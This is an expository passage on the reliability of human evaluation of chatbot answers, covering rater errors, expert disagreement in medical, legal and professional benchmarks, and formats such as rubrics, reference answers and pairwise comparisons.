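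People whose job includes grading also miss errors, even when they have a list of criteria. In *When LLMs Help*, Mahinpei, Druchyna and Ribeiro (2026) had a graduate and an undergraduate teaching assistant independently grade 30 students' attempts at a five-part proof. The two gave the same grade for solution quality on 87% of the 150 parts and for writing quality on 95%. On the two parts of the proof where they agreed least about the solution, their grades matched only 73% and 70% of the time. Their disagreements often arose because one of them had missed an error.

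These were students' proofs rather than chatbot answers, but grading them is much the same task. The result also makes the 87% harder to interpret. An error shows up as a disagreement only when one grader catches it and the other misses it, so the agreements include errors that both missed, and nobody counted those.

Specialists may also miss certain errors because they don't habitually check for them. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) describes ten domain experts who assessed a system that answers questions about academic research. When the system gave full citations, only one of the ten set out to check them, though all presumably knew how to look up a reference. The others noticed incorrect citations only when they happened to come across them.

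The errors that strong models now make can be hard for anyone to see. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 of them with internet access. In one of its failures, it found a relevant published paper and used that paper's starting values instead of the ones the question specified. A rater who knew the paper might recognize the values and be reassured. To catch the error, the rater would have to compare the working with the question line by line.

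### Correct answers marked wrong

Graders can also mark a correct answer wrong. The physicist who contributed each problem in *TheoPhysEval* also supplied a solution, and the researchers graded the agents by whether their numerical answers matched it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to get several problems wrong. When Chandra and colleagues looked more closely and consulted the contributors, they found subtle errors in the original solutions. After the experts corrected these, Astra's answer was right in every such case. Its final score with internet access was 49 out of 50.

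Two other problems did not specify which of several conventions to use, so a correct answer could differ from the contributor's. The team changed the grading key to allow for this.

The error here came from the answer key and didn't involve a rater's impression, but a human rater who relied on the same key would have made the same mistake. A typical problem in the set would take a world expert up to a day to solve without AI, so a rater with a few minutes per answer could only have trusted the key.

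The researchers found these errors by rechecking answers that did not match. This method misses an error in the key when Astra and the contributor make the same mistake, because their answers then match and nobody rechecks them.

Such errors matter more as chatbots improve. Suppose graders catch every wrong answer but reject 5% of the correct ones, and they grade 1,000 answers from each of two chatbots. The first gets 48% right, like ChatGPT in the Stack Overflow study, and the second gets 98% right, like Astra.

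| Share of answers that are correct | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | Share of rejections that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48% | 520 | 24 | 4% |
| 98% | 20 | 49 | 71% |

Nearly all of the weaker chatbot's rejected answers are wrong, but most rejections of the stronger chatbot's answers are the graders' mistakes, even though the graders are just as careful. It would be sensible to have a second person check every low grade for a strong chatbot before assuming that the specialist is right, including A's 1 for Answer 9 if that were a real answer.

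First impressions can also produce this kind of error. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowd workers a reply that the model had written to a different request. The mismatch did not make the reply's facts any less true, and the instructions said to judge the facts regardless of the request. The workers still reported more factual errors in these replies. The researchers suspect that people form an overall opinion first and then expect errors in a reply they think is bad.

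Raters can both miss real errors and flag correct answers. These mistakes can partly cancel out in the total, so a believable error rate does not show that raters flagged the right answers. In *Could AI Leapfrog the Web?* (2025), teachers in Sierra Leone judged 10% of a chatbot's answers to contain inaccurate information, compared with 31% of web search results. The teachers could use books and the web to check. The researchers separately confirmed at least three hallucinations, or invented facts, among 100 of the chatbot's answers. The 10% could include all three or none, and a reader cannot tell without knowing which answers the teachers flagged.

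### When raters share a blind spot

Using several raters helps catch errors only to the extent that they miss different ones. Suppose each person misses 39% of wrong answers, the rate in the Stack Overflow study. Their misses could be anywhere from completely independent of one another to identical, perhaps because they all learned the subject from the same misleading textbook.

| How the raters' misses are related | Two raters agree about a wrong answer | Majority of three misses the error | All three miss the error |
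|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 52% | 34% | 6% |
| Identical | 100% | 39% | 39% |

If the misses are independent, three raters will all approve a wrong answer only 6% of the time, so their unanimous approval is good evidence that the answer is correct. If the misses are identical, even a hundred raters would do no better than one. The raters with identical misses agree perfectly, however, so a researcher who chose between the two panels by their agreement figures would choose the one whose approval is weaker evidence.

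The crowd's response to confident wording suggests that laypeople often miss the same errors, because a confident tone seems to make many of them less alert. In their first experiment, Hosking and colleagues measured agreement about factual errors at 0.64 using Gwet's AC1. This was the lowest figure for any type of error (the highest was 0.94, for refusals), but they describe the whole range as good, and 0.64 would be "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale. In the second experiment, crowd workers recruited from the same website reported factual errors in 2.2% of the confident replies, while the researchers found them in 24.6%. Raters can agree well while missing most errors partly because AC1 can be high when they rarely report one, as simulations by Menzner and Leidner show.

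Agreement among raters is some evidence that an answer is correct if at least one of them would probably have noticed an error, but not if they are all likely to miss the same errors. Researchers can test for this by mixing in answers with known errors, as Bulian and colleagues did, and reporting how many the raters caught. For a technical subject, "our raters found 18 of the 30 errors we planted" would be more informative than any kappa. The planted errors would have to be as subtle as the chatbot's own, since raters who can spot an obvious mistake may still miss a wrong sign in an equation.

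Mixing different kinds of rater also makes shared blind spots less likely. This will often lower agreement, as it does for Answer 9, but low agreement is useful because it helps researchers find the answers they should check. Averaging the grades discards that information. A study could instead send any answer on which two raters differ by two or more points to someone with time to investigate. In the table of ten answers, this rule would pick out Answers 4 and 9. It would miss any error that no rater noticed, so it works only if some raters are able to notice errors.

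### What laypeople can judge

Lay ratings are still useful. Most chatbot users are laypeople, and researchers have to ask them to find out whether they can follow an answer. Specialists may be worse judges of clarity, because they can fill in a missing step or an undefined term without noticing. If C found Answer 9 easy to understand, a 4 for clarity is accurate, and A's knowledge of the error is no reason to change it.

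Lay ratings of usefulness are valid in a narrower sense, because people can tell whether an answer addressed their question and whether they could act on it. They may not know enough to tell whether acting on it would work. Clear instructions for the wrong repair may seem very useful until someone tries them. The caregivers' ratings in the study by Huang and colleagues, for example, show how useful the answers seemed on reading, which is worth knowing if the researchers describe the ratings that way.

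A company may want to know how credible its chatbot seems to customers, and only customers can rate that. But a high credibility rating is good only if the answers are accurate. If they aren't, a high rating means that customers are likely to believe the errors.

A study of technical answers can ask laypeople about clarity and apparent usefulness, ask qualified people with enough time about correctness, and report the results separately. Qualified people will still sometimes disagree about what is correct. A reference answer can spare them some of the checking. Both groups also need a way to say that they cannot judge an answer. The climate study gave its raters an "I don't know" option and skipped any answer that a rater did not understand well enough to evaluate. If C had been able to choose "I don't know" for the accuracy of Answer 9, the study would have had one fewer rating and a more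 accurate average.

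## How much experts disagree about the same answer

Qualified raters catch errors that laypeople miss, but they often grade the same answer differently. Researchers have measured this disagreement in medicine, law, office work and, less directly, astronomy. The studies use different scales and coefficients, so they do not show in which field raters agree most.

### Physicians and HealthBench

HealthBench, a test of medical chatbots that OpenAI published in 2025, includes 60,896 yes-or-no judgments by 186 physicians. For each judgment, a physician read a conversation and a chatbot's reply, then decided whether the reply met one written criterion. The criteria cover matters such as referring emergencies, asking for missing context and expressing suitable uncertainty. The judgments cover 29,511 cases, each pairing one reply with one criterion, and 94% of the cases were judged by exactly two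 physicians.

The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. They judged the criterion met 77% of the time, and two people answering at random at that rate would disagree on about 35%. Agreement beyond chance, calculated as in Scott's pi, is therefore a little under 0.4.

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) looks for the source of the disagreement, first by dividing up the variance in all the judgments. Differences in how strict the physicians were accounted for 2.4%, and differences between criteria, some of which are harder to meet, accounted for 15.8%. The other 81.8% was variance at the level of individual cases that neither factor explained.

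The remaining 81.8% of the variance includes both disagreement between physicians and real differences between replies, because the statistical model has no separate term for the case. The disagreement rate allows a rough split. If two physicians disagree on 22% of cases, the variance within cases is 0.22/2 = 0.11, which is about 61% of the total variance of 0.18. After subtracting the 2.4% for strictness, roughly 58 of the 81.8 percentage points are disagreement about particular cases. The other 23 or so reflect real differences in the quality of the replies.

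Very little predicted which cases the physicians would disagree about. The criterion explained between 3.6% and 6.9% of the variation in disagreement. None of the 300 pairwise comparisons between medical specialties showed a significant difference. Physicians did not seem to agree more within their own specialty either, but this was a weak test because Borgohain and Mariathas had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases they graded. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual graders lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. A model based on features such as the length of the reply and the wording of the criterion ranked a disputed case above an undisputed one 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

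Physicians tended to agree about clearly good and clearly bad replies and to split on borderline ones. They disagreed on 1.9% of cases where the pass rate was above 94% and 38.5% where it was below half, and the fitted curve for disagreement falls again for replies that nearly everyone failed. Part of this pattern is automatic, because the same votes determine both the quality score and the disagreement. In a check that left out the case in question, quality explained about 3% of the variation.

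Missing information also had a modest but clear effect. For 8,526 cases, physicians had separately agreed on the kind of uncertainty in the user's question.

| Uncertainty in the question | Cases | Physicians disagreed | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | 1 (baseline) |
| Real medical uncertainty only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 (0.82–1.25) |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 (2.13–3.06) |

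Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while real medical uncertainty had no detectable effect. Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that researchers could reduce some of the disagreement by writing more complete questions. They note that these categories explain only 3.4% of the variation, so most of the disagreement would probably remain.

The odds ratio of 1.01 is surprising, but medical controversies may still cause disagreement. Physicians assigned these categories by consensus, so the middle row contains questions that doctors recognize as uncertain. Two physicians can easily agree that a reply should admit the evidence is unclear. They could disagree much more if each were sure of a different answer, but the categories do not identify such disputes.

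### Clinicians grading whole answers

In other medical studies, experts give a grade instead of a yes or no. In *ChatGPT Provides High-Quality Responses to Patient Questions*, five anesthesiology specialists graded 22 ChatGPT answers on a four-point scale. Of their 110 ratings, 61.8% were "excellent", 32.7% meant the answer needed minimal clarification, and 5.5% meant it needed moderate clarification. The specialists agreed that no answer was unsatisfactory but disagreed about which were excellent, and the single-rater ICC was only 0.25. The narrow range of grades partly explains the low ICC, but one specialist's grades would still be a poor guide to which answers need more work.

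In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, Cornelisse, Kousa and colleagues (2026) asked 15 clinicians to grade 250 items. Of these, 200 were AI-generated, including answers to health questions, letters between doctors, images and videos, and 50 were replies that physicians posted on Reddit. The clinicians rated how far they agreed that each item met ten criteria, such as accuracy and safety, on a four-point scale with no neutral option.

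Across the four parts of the study, pairs of clinicians gave the same rating between 30.8% and 53.4% of the time. When the researchers merged "agree" with "strongly agree" and "disagree" with "strongly disagree", agreement rose to between 59.3% and 79.6%. Gwet's AC2 ranged from 0.49 to 0.80.

Cornelisse and colleagues think the rise in percentage agreement shows that many clinicians differed in the strength of their opinion but not its direction. That is partly right, but fewer options also produce more matches by chance. Between a fifth and two-fifths of pairs still disagreed about whether an item met a criterion or whether the criterion applied.

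The clinicians may have disagreed partly because the instructions told them to imagine what an expert would have produced and compare the item with that. Eight of the 15 said they were only "somewhat confident" that they could do this. Two clinicians who imagine different ideal answers may grade the same item differently even if both read it carefully.

Agreement can also vary widely between criteria in one study. In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026), two clinicians used a six-point scale to judge AI triage, which advises patients how urgently they need care. They gave identical grades 90% of the time for avoiding medical jargon but only 25% of the time for the accuracy of the diagnosis, though their diagnosis grades were within one point of each other 77.5% of the time. Exact agreement was also low for fluency (40%) and coherence (30%), so the clinicians did not simply agree on style and disagree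 on substance.

Experts sometimes agree closely. *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026) reports ICCs from 0.748 to 0.940 for the average score of five experts. The ICCs for a single expert would be about 0.37 to 0.76 by the Spearman–Brown formula. Agreement was highest on Western diagnosis and lowest on advice about how to take a medicine, perhaps because a diagnosis more often has one right answer.

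### Three psychiatrists with different standards

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) measured agreement among three psychiatrists and also interviewed them. The psychiatrists graded 360 answers from four language models to invented messages about mental health, using a five-point scale for each of eight criteria. They had first practiced and discussed their differences in a 90-minute session, but the single-rater ICC was still only 0.087 to 0.295. They disagreed more about answers involving suicidal thoughts, where safety matters more, than about those involving ADHD.

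The lowest ICC was for whether an answer made the limits of an AI system clear. One psychiatrist, Expert C, scored 332 of the 360 answers a 2 on this criterion. In the interview, C explained that an answer needed to state outright that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. Expert A was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. A's scores averaged 3.8 and C's averaged 2.1.

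Krippendorff's alpha for this criterion was −0.203, which Jafari and colleagues interpret as some raters scoring high when others scored low. Differences in strictness are a likelier explanation. If one rater gave every answer a 2, another gave every answer a 4, and a third gave every answer a 5, alpha would be about −0.5 even though nobody had ranked the answers in the opposite order. The ICC for the same ratings was slightly positive, which also suggests that the psychiatrists were not reversing one another's rankings.

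### Lawyers, other professionals and astronomy

*BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer et al., 2026) tested language models on German law exam problems. Reviewers also graded 45 solutions on a 100-point scale without knowing their source. People had written a third of the solutions alone and a third with AI help, and language models had written the rest. Each solution received three such reviews, and the highest and lowest grades differed by 23.9 points on average. The pass mark is 50, so a gap this large could easily separate a pass from a fail.

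Yet the ICC was 0.84 for the average of the three grades, which corresponds to about 0.64 for one reviewer. The solutions varied so much in quality that the reviewers could usually distinguish strong from weak ones despite the large gaps between their grades. If the grades for a solution follow a bell curve, the average gap corresponds to a standard deviation of about 14 points for one reviewer's grade and 8 points for the average of three. That may be precise enough to rank very different solutions, but not to decide whether a solution with an average of 55 deserves to pass.

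Nagl and colleagues compare this spread with an earlier study by Hufeld, in which 23 graders marked 15 beginners' law exams on Germany's scale from 0 to 18. The gap between the highest and lowest grades averaged 6.47 points in that study and 5.2 in *BenGER*, but this gap tends to grow as more people grade each answer. Adjusting for the number of graders, and again assuming a bell curve, gives a standard deviation of about 1.7 points for Hufeld's graders and 3.1 for the *BenGER* reviewers. The *BenGER* reviewers disagreed nearly twice as much, though they were grading different material.

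*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covered a broader range of professional work, with 220 tasks from 44 occupations. Experts in each occupation ranked unlabeled pieces of work by AI models and human professionals. The graders agreed with one another 71% of the time. They spent more than an hour on each comparison on average, so haste is unlikely to explain most of the disagreement.

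The 71% agreement in *GDPval* is lower than the roughly 78% in HealthBench, but this doesn't show that physicians agree more than other professionals. Chance agreement is about 65% in HealthBench, because most replies met the criterion. It would be 50% in *GDPval* if graders chose between two pieces of work without allowing ties. Correcting for chance would then give just under 0.4 for HealthBench and 0.42 for *GDPval*, which reverses the order. Neither order means much, because the HealthBench physicians judged single criteria while the *GDPval* graders compared whole pieces of work.

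The evidence from science is less direct. Mao (2026), in *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, had AI systems generate astronomy questions from older papers, then checked whether later papers had answered them. Two human raters labeled 90 questions as answered, partially addressed, posed but still open, or not addressed. They chose the same label for just over 40% of the questions, with a kappa of 0.17.

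One rater was a non-expert and the other was a commissioned annotation team, so this does not show that astronomers disagree. They were also judging what became of research questions, not the quality of chatbot answers. Mao mainly blames the labels, which did not define clearly enough when later research had "substantially" answered a question. Experts could also disagree if a rating scale leaves the boundary between two grades unclear.

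### Four causes of the same disagreement

Even with a clear scale, two experts may disagree because the question lacks information. Suppose someone asks whether a dose of medicine is safe without giving the patient's age. A physician who imagines an adult may approve the answer, while one who imagines a child may reject it. The HealthBench result for missing context suggests this happens often enough to matter.

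Experts can also notice the same fault and weigh it differently. Expert A, the psychiatrist who gave the highest grades, looked first for anything that could hurt the user and generally passed answers that avoided direct harm. Expert B considered a safe answer a failure if it was so cold that the user would close the chat and not try again. Both could notice that an answer was cold, but B would take off more points for it.

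Sometimes experts disagree because their field is divided. Experts A and C disagree about how explicitly an AI must state its limits. No fact about an answer would settle this, because they are disputing what such a system should do. Jafari and colleagues consider both positions defensible within psychiatry. Expert A does not regard the missing statement as a fault at all, so the dispute is different from one over how much weight to give a fault.

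Finally, one expert may be mistaken. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists examined the same breast biopsy twice. For biopsies with atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer), the same pathologist reached the same diagnosis only 53% of the time. When the two diagnoses conflict, at least one must be wrong. No physician in HealthBench graded the same case twice, so nobody knows how much of the physicians' disagreement comes from this kind of inconsistency.

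### Why a coefficient cannot identify the cause

In the table of ten answers, rater A gave Answer 9 a 1 and rater C gave it a 4. If C were also a specialist and the answer concerned a computer program, any of the four causes could produce these two grades.

| Cause | Why the grades are 1 and 4 | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | The answer is right for one version of the program, and the question doesn't say which version the user has | The grades move together once both raters know the version |
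| Different weights | Both see the error, but C considers it minor | Both mention the same error in their comments |
| Divided field | The answer recommends a practice that some specialists reject | Each can defend the grade from accepted sources, and discussion changes neither |
| Mistake | C overlooks the error | C changes the grade after seeing a test of the answer |

Krippendorff's alpha with interval distances would be 0.56 in all four cases, because the formula uses only the grades. To find out why the raters disagreed, researchers need other evidence, such as raters' comments, a second round of grading or a corrected question.

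A larger sample of answers would not solve this problem. The 71% agreement in *GDPval*, for example, could arise in two very different situations. In the first, one piece of work is always better and each expert independently recognizes it 82% of the time. In the second, experts always agree on 42% of the comparisons and split evenly on the rest, which are matters of taste. The table shows how often all the graders of a comparison would agree if there are no ties.

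| Graders per comparison | Unanimous if experts make random mistakes | Unanimous if tastes differ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71% | 71% |
| 3 | 57% | 57% |
| 5 | 38% | 46% |
| 9 | 18% | 42% |

Experts may disagree because they make random mistakes or because their tastes differ on only some comparisons. With two or three graders per comparison, a study can't distinguish these explanations, however many comparisons it includes. *GDPval* used three graders for each piece of work. With nine, the difference would be obvious, because unanimous verdicts would become rare if the cause were random mistakes but would remain common if it were differences in taste.

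The distinction also determines whether more graders would help. In the first situation, a majority of three would choose the better piece of work about 92% of the time, and a larger panel would do so more often. In the second, neither piece would be better in more than half of the comparisons, so adding graders would not help with those.

### Noise to average away or information to keep

One view is that disagreement between experts is noise. Borgohain and Mariathas borrow their terms from *Noise*, a 2021 book by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. Level noise is a difference in overall strictness, pattern noise is a difference in how people respond to particular cases, and occasion noise is one person's inconsistency from one time to another. The book's subtitle calls noise "a flaw in human judgment". For example, a law student's grade should not depend on who marks the exam.

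People who take this view usually average the ratings or have another expert settle disagreements. Averaging works well when experts make independent mistakes. A single result is also practical, because a medical team deciding whether to release a chatbot has to choose even when its reviewers disagree.

A single result can hide how much reviewers disagreed before reaching it. In *Reproducible Generative AI Evaluation for Healthcare*, reviewers judged 95.5% of a system's responses correct, but pairs of reviewers reached consensus in only 60.6% of their evaluations. A third reviewer broke the tie in the rest.

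The opposing view is that disagreement is information researchers should keep and report. Jafari and colleagues argue that an average can represent a standard that no expert holds. On the criterion about the limits of AI, the midpoint between Expert A's and Expert C's average scores is about 3, which would be too low for A and too high for C. Adding psychiatrists would not resolve this disagreement, because the average would then depend on how many with each view the study happened to recruit.

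Borgohain and Mariathas point out that keeping the separate ratings would also let researchers distinguish a chatbot that is wrong from one that agrees with a minority of physicians. Nagl and colleagues similarly recommend treating legal grades as a range of plausible expert judgments instead of one true score.

A weakness of this view is that some disagreements are just mistakes. A study that reports a pathologist's slip as a legitimate perspective gives an error the same standing as a considered opinion. People can also make their grades sound more principled afterwards than they were at the time. Jafari and colleagues interviewed only three psychiatrists, after the grading was over, so their evidence that each had a coherent philosophy is suggestive at best.

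*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) says that clinicians can disagree for defensible reasons, for example about whether a medical note is complete enough, and that researchers should keep such disagreement. It also describes an audit of 124 urology consultations in which three urologists reached only slight to fair agreement on whether an AI system's warnings were meaningful. The system's measured accuracy therefore depended on which urologist's judgments the researchers treated as correct.

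Handling disagreements according to their cause seems better than always averaging the grades or always reporting them separately. If one expert has overlooked an error in a technical answer, researchers should correct that grade so that the mistake doesn't distort the average or get reported as an opinion. If experts weigh an error differently or belong to different schools of thought, their separate grades are worth publishing, with an average beside them if someone needs a single figure. If the question lacks information, the experts may have interpreted it differently, in which case the average wouldn't be a valid grade under either interpretation.

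To learn why experts disagree, researchers need to ask them for their reasons while they grade. Clinicians in the study by Cornelisse and colleagues wrote 4,010 comments alongside their 9,600 ratings. A comment such as "wrong dose for a child" can show that the rater assumed a detail that wasn't in the question.

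## Ways of asking that raise agreement on correctness

Researchers can prevent some disagreement about correctness by changing what they ask raters to do. Raters who give an overall grade from 1 to 5 have to find the facts, decide which faults matter and choose a number on their own. In other formats, researchers do part of that work in advance.

In *Beyond Case Law*, Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026) collected 876 questions that people had sent to South Korea's National Fire Agency, along with the agency's official answers. One question about fire-safety law makes a good test case. The law treats a floor as "windowless" if the total area of its windows and other openings is no more than a thirtieth of its floor area, and a windowless floor needs extra equipment such as sprinklers. One person asked whether the floor area of a 1,015 m² floor with an open-air corridor along one side included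 the corridor or stopped at the inner walls. The agency replied that floor area is measured to the centerlines of the structure, whether or not the corridor is open to the outside.

Suppose Answer 9 in the table of ten is a chatbot's reply to this question. It explains the one-thirtieth rule correctly and clearly, and names the decree that contains it, but tells the person to measure to the inner walls and leave out the corridor. If that reduces the area from 1,015 m² to 900 m², the threshold falls from 33.8 m² of openings to 30 m². The owner of a floor with 32 m² of openings would wrongly conclude that the floor needs no sprinklers.

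### One overall score

The simplest format is the single grade that each of the three raters gave. It requires one judgment per answer and no preparation, which is probably why it is so common. Its weakness shows in Answer 9. A gave it a 1 and C gave it a 4, but the grades don't show whether C missed the error or thought it was minor.

### Separate scores for correctness, completeness and clarity

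With separate scores, all three raters might give Answer 9 a 5 for clarity and disagree only on correctness, where a specialist can look into the disagreement. This takes three judgments instead of one, and the researchers have to define each criterion.

Many studies don't define their rating criteria well. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) reviewed 71 studies in which people rated chatbot answers about health. Five did not define their criteria at all. Others used the same word for different things. "Usefulness" could mean relevance, completeness or clarity, depending on the study.

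Correctness and completeness are especially easy to confuse. In *Autorubric* (2026), two sets of labels for the same 50 items had a kappa of only 0.62 for factual accuracy. The labels typically differed in borderline cases, where an omission counted as a factual gap in one set but not in the other. A definition can settle such cases in advance, for example by making a missing warning lower the score for completeness but not for correctness.

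Separate scores do not give C any new knowledge, so C may still give Answer 9 a 4 for correctness. Raters need something to check the answer against. In *One Prompt To Rule Them All* (Siledar, Nath and colleagues, 2024), three raters scored summaries of product reviews on seven criteria, with the reviews in front of them. When they first rated the summaries, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.63 for whether the reviews supported everything in the summary and 0.64 for whether the summary covered the main topics. It was lower for the other five criteria, including fluency (0.55) and coherence (0.43). In the climate study by Bulian and colleagues, raters had little time to look anything up and agreed less about accuracy than about language.

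Researchers who want a single result must also decide how to combine the scores. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) avoids arbitrary weights by counting one essay as better than another only if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. This leaves many pairs unranked. For example, Answer 9 could not be ranked against a correct but muddled answer, because each is better on one criterion.

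*RPC-Bench* (2026) argues for a combined score because separate scores can miss how qualities interact. In its example, the right answer is a list of five items, and a reply gives four of them three times each. The reply is entirely correct and covers 80% of the list, but it is tediously repetitive. The example shows the risk of scoring only correctness and completeness, though a separate score for brevity would also solve the problem.

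### A verdict against a reference answer

In this format, the rater sees the official answer next to the chatbot's and marks the chatbot's as correct or incorrect. C no longer needs to know any building law to reject Answer 9, because the official answer says to measure to the centerlines and Answer 9 says to measure to the inner walls.

Chae and colleagues tested this with two raters, both co-authors, who judged GPT-4o's answers to the agency's questions. The raters had the official answers and the relevant legal texts, and their kappa was 0.88. Chae and colleagues say these materials made reliable judgments possible even without legal expertise. But the authors had also matched the questions to the legal texts while building the test, so they knew the material better than most laypeople.

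The next table compares this result with those of two other studies. In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard, 2026), two people compared 400 short answers with reference answers, 80 from each of five test sets. In *Can Large Language Models Make the Grade?* (Henkel, Boxer and colleagues, 2024), teachers marked 1,710 pupils' answers to science and history questions.

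| Answers | Same verdict | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 100% | 1.00 |
| Mathematics (each of two sets) | 98.8% | 0.97 |
| Reading comprehension (DROP) | 97.5% | 0.95 |
| Fire-safety law | Not reported | 0.88 |
| Questions that combine several facts (HotpotQA) | 92.5% | 0.85 |
| School science and history | 87% | 0.75 |

Out of 80 answers in each set, there was one disagreement in mathematics and six in HotpotQA. Chauhan and colleagues attribute the six to ambiguous reference answers, which is plausible, but a less careful rater could also have produced them. An automated grader had marked half of the answers in each set as wrong, so errors were not rare enough to depress kappa, as they can be in other studies.

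The teachers had the lowest kappa even though they were qualified in the subjects and had model answers. Henkel and colleagues had removed blank answers and any that matched the model answer exactly, which left the harder cases. The teachers mostly disagreed about answers that were partly right but left out something important or added something irrelevant or wrong. With only two options, raters have to mark each of these answers correct or incorrect, and a model answer doesn't show how flawed an answer can be and still count as correct.

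Writing the references takes the most work, and technical subjects require an expert. But graders can use the same reference for every chatbot that answers the question, so the work per answer falls as the study includes more chatbots.

The greatest danger is that the reference is wrong, because every rater who follows it will make the same mistake. If five references out of 100 are wrong, the raters could agree perfectly, with a kappa of 1, and still reject correct answers to those five questions and accept answers that repeat the mistakes. References can also go out of date. South Korea reorganized its fire-safety codes in 2022, and Chae and colleagues found that search engines often still ranked the old versions first.

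Raters who have the source texts as well as the reference can notice when the two conflict. They can also check details that the reference leaves out. The automated grader in the fire-safety study had only the official answer, not the legal texts, and tended to reject more specific replies. Raters should have a way to report that a reference looks wrong, as happened with the physics problems in *TheoPhysEval*.

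### A rubric of yes-or-no criteria

A rubric divides the reference into separate points, each with a weight. The rater checks which points the answer makes, and the researchers add up the weights of those points. A rubric for the fire-safety question might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer 9 |
|---|---|---|
| States the one-thirtieth rule | 2 | Yes |
| Measures floor area to the centerlines | 5 | No |
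| Says that the open corridor makes no difference | 2 | No |
| Names the decree that contains the rule | 1 | Yes |

Answer 9 scores 3 out of 10. Raters A, B and C could all reach this score, because for each criterion they check only whether the answer contains a particular statement. Partly correct answers also cause less trouble than they do with a single verdict, since raters can give credit for some points and not others.

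Agreement on such criteria can be high. *BLUEX v2* (2026) had two reviewers apply yes-or-no criteria to language models' answers to Brazilian university entrance exams. The reviewers agreed on 94.5% of 200 judgments, with a kappa of 0.82. In *DRBench Pro* (2026), annotators with PhD-level training checked long research reports and marked each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. Kappa was 0.84.

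Rubrics can also take a lot of work. The 12 reports in *DRBench Pro* had 3,695 criteria in all, or about 308 each. Two people checked every criterion, which meant more than 600 judgments per report before anyone settled the disagreements. Someone also has to write the criteria, and a new question usually needs a new list.

Raters can disagree even on yes-or-no questions, as the physicians in HealthBench did on more than a fifth of theirs. In *Large language models as sources of diabetic retinopathy patient education*, five raters judged whether chatbot answers about an eye disease were safe, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.58. The ICC for their accuracy scores was 0.84, though the two coefficients are not directly comparable. To answer "Is this safe?", a rater has to decide what counts as a risk and how much risk is acceptable. A more specific question, such as "Does it say to measure to the centerlines?",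 leaves much less to decide.

The weights can also hide a serious error. With equal weights, Answer 9 would score 50% instead of 30%, even if the raters ticked the same criteria. Even 30% seems too high for an answer that could leave a building without sprinklers. One solution is to fail any answer that misses an essential criterion, however many others it meets.

### A pairwise comparison

The rater can also read two answers to the same question and choose the better one. This avoids differences in strictness, because nobody has to decide what a 4 means. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgments, individual raters' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 when they scored items one at a time, and the share of their scores at the ends of the scale ranged from 10% to 81%. Their rankings were more alike when they compared pairs.

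Developers of early chat models relied heavily on comparisons. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes the predecessor of ChatGPT, about 40 contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time. The table shows their agreement and that of raters in three other studies. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) used comparisons of summaries. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) had 58 people, mostly graduate students, compare chatbot answers. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had three experts judge each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. The last column gives the published kappa for the research reports and, for the other studies, an estimate that sets chance agreement at one half, or one third when raters could declare a tie.

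| Comparisons | Agreement | Beyond chance |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 2020 | 73% | 0.46 |
| Instructions, contractors who supplied training data, 2022 | 72.6% | 0.45 |
| Instructions, separate group, 2022 | 77.3% | 0.55 |
| Chatbot answers, ties included, 2023 | 63% | 0.45 |
| Chatbot answers, ties left out, 2023 | 81% | 0.62 |
| Research reports, 2026 | 71.4% | 0.43 |

Agreement has hardly changed in six years, and the 71% in *GDPval* is similar. Raters may still have improved, since the answers they compare have become longer and better. The figures also depend on how ties are handled, because leaving them out removes the closest comparisons, which are the hardest to agree on.

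Agreement also depends on the subject. For the research reports, kappa was about 0.50 for law and 0.48 for science and technology, but 0.35 for the arts. In *AttuneBench* (2026), which tests emotional intelligence, pairs of raters agreed on only 57.6% of comparisons on average, and kappa ranged from −0.02 to 0.23.

All of these kappas are lower than those for verdicts against a reference, partly because the raters were choosing the answer they thought better overall, and correctness was only one consideration. The contractors in the 2022 study were told to put helpfulness first when they supplied training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Researchers who want to compare answers on correctness need to ask raters specifically about correctness.

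### How votes become a ranking

To turn votes into a ranking, researchers usually give each chatbot a score r and assume that the difference between two scores determines how often raters prefer one to the other. In the Bradley–Terry model, a standard version of this idea,

$$\log\frac{P(X\text{ preferred to }Y)}{P(Y\text{ preferred to }X)} = r_X - r_Y$$

Suppose raters prefer chatbot X to Y in 70% of votes and Y to Z in 60%, which are odds of 7 to 3 and 3 to 2. If Z has a score of 0, Y's score is log(3/2) = 0.41 and X's is 0.41 + log(7/3) = 1.25. The model then predicts that raters would prefer X to Z in 78% of votes, even if nobody had compared them. Percentages from real votes are rarely this consistent, so a computer finds the scores that fit them best.

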